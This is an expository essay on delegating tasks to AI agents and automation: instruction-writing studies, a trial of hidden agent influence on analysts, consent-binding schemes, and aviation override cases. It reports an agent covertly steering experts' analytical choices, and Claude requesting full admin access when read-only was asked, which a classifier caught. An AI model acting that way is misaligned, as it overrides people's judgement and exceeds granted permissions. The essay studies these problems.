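Many people don't expect an AI system to fill gaps well, so they write it longer instructions. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals at their own institution to describe a project lasting several months, once for a human colleague and once for an AI system. Participants had 20 minutes for each version, and the order varied. They wrote an average of 346 words for the AI and 175 for the colleague.

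The title compares instructions for colleagues to a compass and instructions for an AI to railway tracks. Participants gave colleagues the purpose of the project and some open questions, and trusted them to work out the rest. They gave the AI exact lists of outputs, approved sources of information, and points at which it must stop and report. One participant feared that an AI told only to "use a database" would pick a powerful one that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would understand that the project needed something simple. Another told the AI to wait for approval of its search terms before starting a literature review.

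Railway tracks move decisions from the executor to the person, and to the start of the task, when the person knows least. Participants often had no clear picture of what they wanted at that point. They said they would prefer an AI that questioned the goal and pointed out ambiguities before it began, without the courtesies a colleague expects. Petridis and colleagues suggest that the system first produce a rough draft, or carry out a small version of the whole task, so that people can recognise a wrong choice instead of having to foresee it. They also suggest agreeing in advance when the AI should check in, which resembles the planned renegotiation of a contract. They haven't built or tested any of these ideas.

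No AI carried out the instructions, so the study shows what people believe about AI but not whether the longer instructions work better. The participants were early adopters who had in mind models such as Claude 3.7 and GPT-5. Newer models have since overtaken these, so the participants' caution may already be out of date for some of the gaps they were trying to close.

### A trial in which a coin set the agent's preference

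Users who leave many details to an agent may still expect to make the important choices themselves. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report a randomised trial that tested this assumption. They asked 50 professional analysts to use Claude Code to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts specialised in causal inference, the use of data to work out what caused what.

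About 40% of the cooperative's members had signed up for the service. The board wanted to know whether to extend it to all farms or end it, and would extend it if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4%. The board hadn't said what it meant by productivity. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the four choices that this and other gaps left to the analysts:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost
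- whether to compare how farms changed over time (a method called difference-in-differences) or compare farms directly and adjust for their other differences
- whether to estimate the effect on the enrolled farms or on the full membership
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produce more

These choices again give sixteen defensible analyses. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, notes that each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points. With a threshold of 3 to 4%, the choices could decide what happens to the service.

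A coin flip determined which option the analyst's agent would favour for each of the four choices and for the final recommendation. The analysts didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its assigned option, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly favoured the other option.

The analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, when chance would have produced 50%. If people follow the agent 86% of the time, they choose a given option 86% of the time when the agent favours it and 14% of the time when it doesn't. The difference, 72 percentage points, is the effect of the coin flip. Herdagdelen and colleagues had registered four measures, with these results:

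| What they measured | Effect of the agent's preference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an option in the four analytical decisions | 72 points | below 0.001 |
| The final recommendation | 17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy at odds with one's own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |
| Switching after having taken a side | 53 points | below 0.001 |

A p-value of 0.069 means that an effect at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time if the agent's preference made no difference, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The trial was less likely to detect an effect here because each analyst made four analytical decisions but only one recommendation. The agent also influenced the recommendation indirectly, through the four earlier decisions. In an analysis the researchers hadn't planned, the agent's assigned preferences on those decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations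 to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

The analysts' own accounts revealed little of this. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. In explaining their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent at all. None suspected that someone had assigned the agent its preferences, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report.

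An analyst might follow the agent because its argument is persuasive or because agreeing is easier, and the trial data can't fully distinguish these reasons. In 39% of the decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent usually spoke first, often before the analyst had formed a view, and rarely explained why a competent person might choose differently. But when the agent disagreed with analysts who had already taken a side, the analysts still switched in 60% of cases.

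### How far the result reaches

The trial was small and used a single task with invented data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had two years' experience or less in analysis. Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had begun, so registration gave less protection against choosing an analysis to suit the results. This is a bigger concern for the borderline 17-point effect than for the 72-point effect, which is too large to be easily explained by such choices.

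A more serious limit is that the researchers told the agent to advocate. An ordinary agent might present both options, and its users might then follow it less. But it would probably still have preferences, because when the researchers assigned none, the agent chose the same combination of five options, out of 32 possible, in 91% of runs. If many teams use the same model, its preferences could create a false consensus among their separate analyses. Alizadeh and colleagues found much more variety between runs on their immigration task, so the size of this danger probably depends on the task and on how much of the method the agent has to devise.

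The trial also produced evidence in the agent's favour. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, says that 6% of the analyses made with the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those made without it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. But the comparison group was only 11 analysts, who had chosen to work without AI, so the percentages represent about three people in 50 and six in 11, and the groups may have differed in other ways. The gap is still large enough to take seriously, and it is compatible with the main result, because an agent can prevent mistakes in carrying out an analysis and still determine which analysis the person does.

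### When neither option is wrong

As Herdagdelen and colleagues point out, the standard definition of over-reliance assumes that the decision has a right answer. Yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost are both reasonable measures of productivity, so an analyst who adopted either one because the agent argued for it did not over-rely on the agent in the usual sense. The choice wouldn't affect a reviewer's catch rate either, since there is no error to catch. The coin flip measured the agent's influence, because many analysts would have delivered a different analysis if the coin had landed the other way.

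Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use a distinction from the economists Aghion and Tirole that fits this result. Formal authority is the right to have one's preferred choice carried out, and real authority is the capacity to bring that about in practice. The analysts kept formal authority over every decision, but the agent's preference determined most of them. The programming figures are also harder to interpret for this reason, because some of the planning decisions that the classifier attributed to people may have followed an earlier suggestion from the agent.

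A choice that textbooks leave open may still have a right answer for the person who made the request. Farmers short of land might care most about yield per hectare, and farmers short of cash about yield per unit of cost. The board could probably have said which it meant if anyone had asked. Potassium levels of 3.5 and 4.5 are both normal, but the doctor may want only one for this patient. If the executor picks a target and explains it well, the doctor may approve it without noticing that there was a choice.

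### Asking for the person's view first

Herdagdelen and colleagues propose that agents make such choices visible as they work. An agent could present the best argument for each option, or ask for the person's view before giving its own. People could state their assumptions aloud, and organisations could decide which choices need a person's independent judgement and set aside time for them. Otherwise, a signature on a recommendation becomes weaker evidence that the signer reached it independently. Turner, who writes about data analysis, thinks users can partly address this problem with standing instructions for the agent to point out each choice and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently.

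The trial didn't test these proposals, but it gives some reason to expect that asking for the person's view first would help only partly. Analysts who had already taken a side gave way more often than not when the agent disagreed. But they may not have felt strongly about their views, and this agent was arguing for one option. An agent that asked for the person's view and then set out both sides might change fewer minds.

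To limit questions, the hospital could specify in its guideline how often to retest and how much to order at a time, which are two of the four choices in the potassium case. The executor would then have to ask the doctor only about the target and the hour, and would have to ask before suggesting an answer to either.

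## Keeping the exact action within what the person meant

Even if a guideline sets how often to retest and how much to order at a time, the executor still has to turn the doctor's request into one dose at one rate, and it can depart from what the doctor meant. To guard against this, designers can limit the executor to plans that both sides know by name, have it write out the goals and limits it finds in the request, let it ask questions, or tie the doctor's consent to one exact order.

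| Technique | What goes in | What comes out at step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Named plans | A plan's name, the details it requires and any extra limits | A complete order, or a report that no order fits |
| Goals and constraints | The request in ordinary words | A list of aims and limits for the executor to plan within |
| Asking | A choice the request leaves open | A question for the doctor, or a decision to go ahead |
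| Consent tied to the action | One exact order, the stated intent, the rules and the evidence | Permission for that order alone, or a refusal |

### Calling a plan by name

Christopher Miller, Raja Parasuraman and their colleagues modelled Playbook, an interface for directing unmanned vehicles, on sports teams. A coach calls a play by name, and the players, who have all learned it, work out their own movements within it.

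Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a prototype for planning the missions of unmanned combat aircraft. The operator picks a play such as "airfield denial", which the software defines as an approach, an attack and a return. The operator must then supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The operator can keep adding detail, down to single waypoints, or hand the unfinished plan to an automated planner, which completes it or reports that it can't, for instance because the target is too far away for the fuel on board. Five selections could be enough to produce a workable plan for several aircraft.

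Miller distinguishes five kinds of instruction, each of which puts a different duty on the machine. The right-hand column adds the potassium case.

| The person gives | The machine must | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Reach it by any available means, or report that it can't | 3.5 mmol per litre by 8 am |
| A plan | Follow it regardless of the outcome, or report that it can't | The hospital's standard infusion |
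| Things to avoid | Avoid them, or report that it can't | Any rate above 10 mmol an hour |
| Things to include | Include them, or report that it can't | A blood test before each new bag |
| Priorities | Make the best trade-off it can | The heart before the deadline |

An executor given only the goal might reach 3.5 at a rate no doctor would choose, while one given only the plan would keep giving the standard infusion to a patient who wasn't responding. Miller therefore intends the five to be combined. The aircraft prototype accepted only plans and things to include, so a doctor using a system like it could not have ruled out a rate. Miller expected that adding goals and things to avoid would take fairly small changes. A separate prototype, for sharing out communications capacity on a battlefield, handled priorities.

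In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, Miller (2005) proposes letting the person also set how much authority the machine has over each part of a play and which resources it may use. A drone might plan its own route but need approval to take off. Similarly, the executor could choose the bag of fluid by itself but need consent to start the pump, and it could have access to only one bag at a time.

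*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments with a simple Playbook. Participants supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. Against an opponent who switched unpredictably between attack and defence, plays raised the success rate and shortened the missions. People did best when they could use both plays and manual control, although this slightly increased their workload. In the last experiment, flexible interfaces gave better results than restricted ones with four robots but not with eight, possibly because people supervising eight robots had no time to use the extra choices.

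In a later test, *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018), six pairs of young men, all regular video gamers, shared three or five simulated drones. According to the abstract, Playbook "demonstrated better performance overall", but its average score of 0.662 was not significantly different from the 0.616 for manual control. With Playbook, participants marked 66% of civilian vehicles correctly, compared with 58% under manual control, and took about half as long to attack an armed vehicle in the urban area. They also answered fewer chat messages. The three available plays closely matched the tasks, so the study doesn't show how people fare when no play fits.

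For step 4, the hospital could write a play called "potassium by vein, heart patient" that requires a target and a time. Suppose each 10 mmol raises the level by about 0.1, the ratio behind MedAgentBench's dosing rule. At 10 mmol an hour, reaching 3.5 would take 70 mmol and seven hours, and reaching 4.5 would take 170 mmol and seventeen hours. If the doctor set a target of 4.5 by 8 am, the planner would report at 10 pm that no order fits. Real patients respond less predictably, but even this rough check would show the doctor a conflict that wasn't apparent in the original sentence.

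The technique fails when the patient isn't one the play was written for. If the hospital has no play for failing kidneys, a busy doctor may call the closest one, and the executor will carry it out as written. Because doctors call plays by name, a doctor who has used the same play for a year may also not know that someone has changed its retests from hourly to every four hours.

### Writing the intent as goals and constraints

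A library of plays covers only the situations its writers foresaw. Armed forces handle the rest partly through "commander's intent", a statement of what a mission must accomplish and what counts as success, which lets subordinates adapt when the plan no longer fits. In *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language*, Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues (2023) tried to extract this intent automatically from ordinary language. They represented it as goals, which the commander wants to varying degrees, and constraints, which any solution must meet.

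Tambwekar and colleagues used the board game Risk and collected 1,053 examples from 230 players. In each example, a player placed troops on a map, rated six goals from −100 to 100 and chose up to eight constraints from a list of 190. A goal might be to fight as many battles as possible, and a constraint might be to keep troops on a certain continent. The player then described the strategy in about 100 words. The researchers trained a small language model to recover the goals and constraints from the description and the troop positions, and tested it on 30 examples it had not seen. For comparison, they gave the same task to 114 people recruited online and to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5.

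| | Goals right, out of 6 | Constraints right, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 2.76 | 5.53 |
| People | 1.87 | 4.28 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 2.10 | 3.80 |

A goal counted as right if the answer fell in the correct band out of five, so random guessing would get 1.2 right on average. The best system got fewer than half the goals right. Players had chosen their goals and constraints before writing, which probably made their descriptions easier to interpret than an ordinary request.

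Far more capable models have since replaced GPT-3.5, so its scores are weak evidence of what a current model could extract. But some of the errors probably came from the examples, and no person or model can reliably recover a preference that the writer left out. The paper notes that players may have used the −100 to 100 scale differently, so the same words could go with different ratings. The trained model may have beaten people partly by learning how this group tended to use the scale.

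Engineers can avoid the extraction problem by writing the requirement formally. In *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026), software sends a language model a formal requirement for part of a robot's behaviour, along with earlier failed attempts and their counterexamples. The researchers can also replace the requirement with a plain-language task to compare the two. A formal requirement is practical for a robot that engineers will use many times, but a busy doctor won't write one for each dose.

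At step 4, the executor would have to turn the doctor's sentence into a list of goals and constraints. "At least 3.5 by 8 am" is a goal, and "no more than 10 mmol an hour" is a constraint. "Without endangering the heart" is harder to classify. If the executor records it as a goal, even a very important one, a planner may accept some danger to the heart in exchange for speed. Recording it as a constraint prevents that, but the executor then needs something measurable, such as a maximum rate or a change in the heart trace that must stop the pump.

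Missing constraints are the main danger, because a plan that breaks an unrecorded limit passes every later check. The trained model got 69% of the constraints right on average. If errors were independent, it would get all eight right only about 5% of the time, and even a model that was right 99% of the time would get at least one constraint wrong in about 8% of requests. The executor should therefore show its list to the doctor before planning. A doctor may notice that "one bag at a time" is missing from a list of five limits, but is less likely to notice the omission in a finished order for 40 mmol.

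### When a question is worth asking

Showing the doctor a list is one way of asking, and every question costs the doctor some attention. Decision theory gives a rule for when to pay that cost. The executor first works out the expected loss if it acts on its best guess, then the expected loss if it knew the answer. The difference is the gain from asking, and it should ask when:

expected loss without the answer − expected loss with the answer > cost of interrupting

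Suppose, with invented figures, that the executor intends to order the whole night's potassium at 10 pm and doesn't know whether the doctor's target is 3.5 or 4.5. It estimates a 70% chance that the target is 3.5. Aiming too low loses 20 units, because the patient will need more treatment tomorrow. Aiming too high loses 200, because the patient gets more potassium than the doctor wanted. Asking the doctor loses 2, as before.

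| The executor | Loss if the doctor means 3.5 | Loss if the doctor means 4.5 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims for 3.5 | 0 | 20 | 6 |
| Aims for 4.5 | 200 | 0 | 140 |
| Asks first | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The executor should ask, because its best guess loses 6 units on average and the right answer would remove that loss. If it were more than 90% sure of 3.5, the gain from asking would fall below 2 units and it should go ahead. It should also go ahead if asking meant waking the doctor, which would lose 8 units.

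The calculation assumes that the doctor answers correctly. If a hurried doctor sometimes picks the wrong target and the executor has to follow the answer, asking is worthwhile only if the doctor makes this mistake less than about 2.7% of the time. Above that rate, mistaken answers of "4.5" do more harm than the question prevents.

A question is also useless if every answer leads to the same action. If the executor orders one bag at a time, both targets require the same first 40 mmol, so it doesn't need to know the target at 10 pm. The target first matters for the second bag, because by the rough ratio above, a target of 3.5 needs only another 30 mmol. The executor could ask about the target at 2 am, when it has to seek consent for that bag anyway. But if the doctor is free at 10 pm and asleep at 2 am, asking early is still less of a burden on the doctor.

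The formula works only if the executor recognises that the request has two meanings. If it is certain that "normal" means 4.5, the formula assigns no value to asking, so the executor never asks, even if it has badly misunderstood the request.

Overman and Bayati's 2025 experiment largely avoided this difficulty because the designers had marked the risky points. Two studies from 2026 suggest that agents often settle open choices themselves unless something prompts them to ask, although neither was designed to measure this. Alizadeh and colleagues' programming agents filled the gaps in a published method without asking. The agent in Herdagdelen and colleagues' trial seldom made the case for the alternative, but it had been instructed to argue for one side. None of the three studies reliably measures how often an ordinary agent would ask a real user about an ambiguity that nobody had marked.

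A second program can prompt the agent to ask. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated classifier that reviews the programming agent's actions before they run. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. This check doesn't depend on the agent noticing its own uncertainty, but it responds to actions that look harmful, so an order aimed at 4.5 instead of 3.5 could pass without anyone asking which the doctor wanted.

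How much thought people give a question probably depends on what it asks them to decide. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. Plans may contain more to object to, but the gap also fits the idea that people engage more with a choice of approach than with a command. For the potassium dose, "Should I aim for 3.5 or 4.5?" is likely to get more thought than "May I set the pump to 250 ml an hour?"

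### Consent to one exact action

An answer or a signature given early may not cover what the executor finally does. A doctor might approve a plan at 9 pm, but by 10 the executor might have changed the rate or the laboratory might have posted a new result. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and Wang, 2026) sets out rules for tying permission to the final action. Wu, Zhang, Wang and their co-author all work for Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology, a security company with an obvious interest in the approach.

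The method starts with a structured statement of intent, which records who may act, for what purpose, within what limits and for how long. The executor then submits one fully specified action. Software checks that the action stays within the intent and satisfies two sets of rules. A basic policy sets limits that nobody can relax for an individual case, and an operational policy can only add restrictions. For example, the trust's ceiling of 10 mmol an hour could belong to the basic policy, and a ward could lower it to 8 but not raise it to 12. Each policy can also require evidence, such as a recent blood test or the doctor's consent. Evidence that is missing, expired, contradictory or of unknown status doesn't count.

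If every check passes, the software can issue a permission that works once and only for that action. The software identifies the action by a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from all the details that matter, so changing any of them produces a different code. It checks the conditions again when the permission is used.

In the paper's example, a company's treasury asks to transfer at most 10,000 units of a digital currency to an approved recipient called Alice. The executor proposes 7,500. The operational policy sets a maximum of 9,000, so a transfer of 9,500 would fit the request but still fail. Several changes would void the permission:

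| What changes after consent | In the money transfer | At step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The action | The recipient becomes Bob | 250 ml an hour becomes 500 |
| The evidence | The approval expires | A newer kidney result arrives |
| The rules | The company revises its limits | The trust revises its guideline |
| The circumstances | The account's balance changes | The patient moves to a ward without heart monitoring |
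| The time | The permitted period ends | Nobody has started the pump by 10:30 pm |

When a permission is voided, the software has to decide again, and it may allow the same action under the new conditions.

Wu and colleagues built a small version for this one kind of money transfer. All 34 fixed test cases and all 15 checks on changed or expired permissions gave the expected results. In each of 100 trials, the team sent 32 simultaneous requests to use the same permission, and exactly one succeeded. The team wrote its own tests, and the program moved no real money. The results show that software can apply the rules consistently, but they don't show how well the method would protect a bank or a hospital.

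The method also can't detect an error in the stated intent. It starts after a person or program has turned the request into a structured statement, so if that statement gives a target of 4.5 when the doctor meant 3.5, every later check will enforce the mistake. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the method protects nothing if the executor can achieve the same effect by another route. A consent check on the ordering system is of little use if the executor can also send commands directly to the pump.

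Designers also have to decide which changes in circumstances should void a permission. The paper's basic rules require the recorded circumstances to match exactly, so even a deposit that made the transfer safer would void the permission. A patient's record changes all night. If every temperature reading voided the doctor's consent, the doctor would have to keep renewing it and might stop reading the requests. If only a change in blood potassium voided it, the executor could start the pump after a kidney result that should have prevented that.

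An incident that Anthropic reported in August 2026 shows why the check should cover the exact action. Someone at the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier detected the mismatch before the role took effect.

An administrator can read bills, so granting the role would have achieved what the user asked for, and the action would have passed a check on whether it met the goal. The problem was everything else the role allowed, which a check could detect only by comparing the powers granted with those requested. Similarly, giving potassium at 40 mmol an hour would raise the patient's level by morning, but that is four times the permitted rate.

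Unlike the method of Wu and colleagues, Anthropic's classifier compares actions with what the user asked for in ordinary language. It therefore needs no structured statement, but it depends on a trained system's judgement, which Anthropic accepts can be wrong. With the structured statement "read billing data, change nothing", a fixed rule could have refused the administrative role every time. A play for billing access that always used the same read-only role would have left the agent no role to choose.

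### One dose under all four techniques

At 9:50 pm, the doctor calls the play for giving intravenous potassium to heart patients and adds the request in words. The executor lists the goals and constraints it found and asks whether to aim for a potassium level of 3.5 or 4.5. The doctor chooses 3.5, adds the missing constraint "one bag at a time", and consents to 40 mmol in a litre at 250 ml an hour, starting by 10:30. At 10:10, before the pump has started, the laboratory posts a new kidney result, which voids the consent. The result is normal, and the doctor consents again.

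These checks take the doctor a few minutes and catch a missing limit, an unclear target and an outdated approval. But they all rely on the reading of 2.8, and none would reveal a mislabelled blood sample.

Starting the pump uses up the permission, and in Wu and colleagues' scheme nobody can revoke a permission after its use. That suits a money transfer, which is complete at that moment, but the infusion still has four hours to run. If the heart trace changes at 11 pm, withdrawing consent will not stop the potassium, so the nurse or the executor has to stop the pump.

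## Who prevails when person and machine disagree and time is short

Suppose that at 11 pm the patient's heart rhythm becomes unstable. The nurse thinks low potassium is the cause and wants to raise the potassium infusion from 10 to 25 mmol an hour. The executor classifies the same trace as a sign of too much potassium and moves to stop the pump. Either could be right, and the patient may not survive long enough for a laboratory test to settle it. The hospital therefore has to decide beforehand whose action stands.

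One way to decide who prevails is to limit what the person can do. The person cannot exceed a hard limit, but can override a soft one despite its warning or resistance. Many infusion pumps have both. On this ward, the pump might require the nurse to confirm any rate above 10 mmol an hour, the trust's ordinary maximum, and block any rate above 20, its emergency maximum.

### Limits on Airbus and Boeing airliners

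Airbus and Boeing differ on whether a pilot can override the flight limits in airliners whose computers relay the pilot's commands to the wings and tail. In normal operation, an Airbus A320 will not bank beyond 67 degrees, even if the pilot holds the sidestick fully to one side. The computers also prevent the pilot from pulling more than 2.5 g (two and a half times the force of gravity) or raising the nose so far that the wings stall and lose much of their lift. On a Boeing 777, the control wheel becomes heavier beyond 35 degrees of bank, and the column becomes heavier near a stall, but a pilot who uses enough force can overcome the resistance.

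Hard limits let a pilot act at once. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back and get nearly the steepest climb available, without judging how close the wings are to stalling. A pilot can override soft limits, which matters because designers can't foresee every emergency, and saving the aircraft may require risking damage to it. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet above the Pacific. The crew pulled about 5 g while recovering, which damaged the aircraft, but they landed it. With a limit of 2.5 g, they might not have had enough height to recover. But a hard limit on bank might have prevented the roll that began the dive.

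Hard limits also depend on working sensors. When the speed sensors on Air France flight 447 became blocked over the Atlantic in 2009, the Airbus's computers switched off the stall protection as well as the autopilot, and the crew stalled the aircraft. Pilots used to a hard limit may therefore have to notice that it has gone while dealing with the fault that removed it.

### Two instructions over Überlingen

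On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet near Lake Constance. A controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart. Both aircraft also carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system whose computers exchange signals and give the two crews opposite instructions. TCAS doesn't move the controls, so it works only if the pilots obey it. The times below come from the German accident investigators' *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004).

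| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic | |
| 43 | | | Tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | Starts down; TCAS calls for a climb | TCAS calls for a descent, and the captain soon complies | |
| 33 | Copilot points out the call to climb | | |
| 29 | Continues down | | Repeats the instruction |
| 22 | | TCAS calls for a faster descent | |
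| 13 | | Reports a TCAS descent | Misses the report |
| 8 | TCAS calls for a faster climb | | |

The collision killed all 71 people aboard the two aircraft. The controller had authority over both but didn't know what instructions TCAS had issued to their crews, because no equipment sent those instructions to the ground. He was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested, and he was also guiding a delayed Airbus towards another airport. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and, without his knowledge, the visual conflict alarm on his screen. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the conflict about two minutes before the collision but couldn't reach him. When the Tupolev began to descend, the Zurich controller turned back to the Airbus.

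The Tupolev's crew knew of both instructions and had to choose between them. When the copilot objected, the instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The crew didn't allow for the likelihood that TCAS was sending the other aircraft down too. Their manual gave the controller priority, while the Boeing crew's rules gave it to TCAS. According to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, both crews were following their own procedures.

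Either instruction might have prevented the collision if both crews had given it the same priority. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would probably have passed below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level, though closer than the rules allowed. If both crews had followed TCAS, one would have climbed while the other descended.

The BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so is too dangerous, and never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. TCAS doesn't need better judgement than a controller to justify this rule, because it can coordinate the two aircraft, which the controller couldn't do without seeing its instructions. There is also little time for discussion. The FAA explains that at that height the instruction comes about 35 seconds before the closest approach, and TCAS is designed on the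 assumption that pilots respond within five seconds. FlightGlobal quotes the investigators as saying that the system "provides only one procedure" at that point, which is to follow it. The investigators also wanted aircraft to send TCAS instructions to controllers automatically.

### Repeated trim on the 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS could move the horizontal tail without pilot input. Boeing added it so that the new model would handle like earlier 737s when its nose was high. If a sensor showed too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the tail to bring the nose down. Pilots could reverse the movement with a trim switch on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. Pilots could also cut power to the tail's motor with two switches between the seats.

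On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes more than 20 automatic nose-down movements in six minutes. The crew fully countered all but the last few, which they countered only partly. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

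The pilots had the authority to switch off the motor, but their manual and training hadn't mentioned MCAS. A stall warning shook the captain's control column for most of the flight, and the pilots' instruments showed different speeds and heights. The captain pulled back on the column within two seconds of the first nose-down movement. Pulling back normally interrupts such a movement, but Boeing had designed the plane so that this didn't work while MCAS was operating. Later the first officer took over and trimmed the nose up by less than MCAS was trimming it down. The force on the column eventually reached 103 pounds, above the 75 pounds that certification rules allow for short periods.

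A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. They cut power to the motor and landed safely, but it took them 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem and find that solution.

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had more information when a similar fault occurred on 10 March 2019. Regulators had by then ordered airlines to give pilots instructions on MCAS, though not formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The crew apparently cut power to the motor, which stopped further movements of the tail but didn't undo the earlier ones. The tail was still pushing the nose down, and they had to keep pulling back to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that someone had restored the power. MCAS acted again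 five seconds later, and the aircraft dived, killing all 157 people on board.

Boeing had followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would promptly recognise and correct unwanted trim. Its simulator tests moved the tail as MCAS would, but didn't include repeated movements or the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off. During development, Boeing had raised the largest single movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The tail could move 4.2 degrees nose-down, so two uncorrected movements could now take it to the limit, instead of seven. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions hadn't adequately accounted for how multiple alarms could affect pilots' responses.

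MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and a pilot who overrode it had to do so again every few seconds. A crew could respond every time and still lose control if each correction fell a little short.

### Fighters that pull themselves up

Since 2014, American F-16 fighters have carried an automatic ground-collision avoidance system that can take control from the pilot. Pilots sometimes black out in hard turns or lose track of the ground while concentrating on a target. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at about 5 g and then returns control to the pilot.

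In 2016, a student pilot blacked out in a turn over Arizona, and the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled the aircraft out of its dive while an instructor radioed the student to recover. By the early 2020s, Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. That is a manufacturer's count with no comparison group, but an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would almost certainly have crashed without the system.

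The pilot keeps authority over the flight until the last moments and can cancel the automatic pull-up. The system has data on the aircraft's position and the terrain, but not on what the pilot is trying to do. Its developers therefore put avoiding harm and not impeding the pilot's mission ahead of preventing collisions. They designed it to act so late that a pilot who had seen the danger would normally have pulled up already. As a result, it seldom overrules a pilot who is awake and knows where the ground is.

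Like MCAS, the F-16 system acts without the pilot's approval, but it makes one short manoeuvre against a hazard it can calculate, and its pilots know about the system. In an unnecessary pull-up, the pilot usually loses a few seconds and some height. The system still depends on accurate data, and a terrain map won't help it avoid another aircraft.

### How long people need to take over

Some automated cars do the opposite and hand the problem to a person. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports a simulator test of 26 drivers at 70 miles an hour, in which the car asked them to take over when there was no emergency. They took a median of about 4.5 seconds when they had nothing else to do and about 6 seconds when they were busy with another task. Individual times ranged from about 2 seconds to almost 26.

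People respond faster in urgent situations. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over. The averages for different test conditions ranged from under 1 second to nearly 20. Drivers took longer when they were holding a phone or tablet, when the warning was only visual, and when they hadn't yet experienced a takeover in the experiment. These times mostly measure how long the driver takes to start steering or braking, and a driver who grabs the wheel quickly may not yet understand what is happening on the road.

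At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 190 metres in 6 seconds and 800 metres in 26. A designer who allowed the median 6 seconds would give about half the busy drivers too little time, so the slow end of the range matters more than the average. Long periods of watching can also dull a driver's vigilance and skill, which a short experiment may not capture.

For an override to prevent harm, the person has to complete several stages before the harm becomes unavoidable:

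time to notice + time to understand + time to act + time for the action to work < time available

Suppose a fault makes the potassium pump run at 100 mmol an hour, ten times the intended rate. If the nurse needs six minutes to hear the alarm, reach the bed and stop the pump, the patient will have received 10 mmol, a full hour's dose. That is dangerous, but stopping the pump still prevents most of the overdose. If the fault instead empties the whole bag in five minutes, the nurse will arrive too late for even a working stop button to help. Only a faster safeguard, such as a valve that closes automatically when the flow is too high, could protect the patient.

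The 737 MAX crews had a similar problem. The captain of Lion Air 610 reacted in less than two seconds but used a control that no longer stopped the movement. The earlier crew spent most of its 3 minutes and 40 seconds understanding the fault, so faster reflexes wouldn't have shortened that time much.

### Rules for transferring control

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) presents a framework for robots and other AI systems that act physically. It assigns fast hazards, such as collisions and loss of balance, to automatic protection in the machine. It leaves ambiguous cases, permissions and the choice of how to recover to people, if there is enough time. The automatic response need not be to stop, since a robot supporting a person could injure them by stopping.

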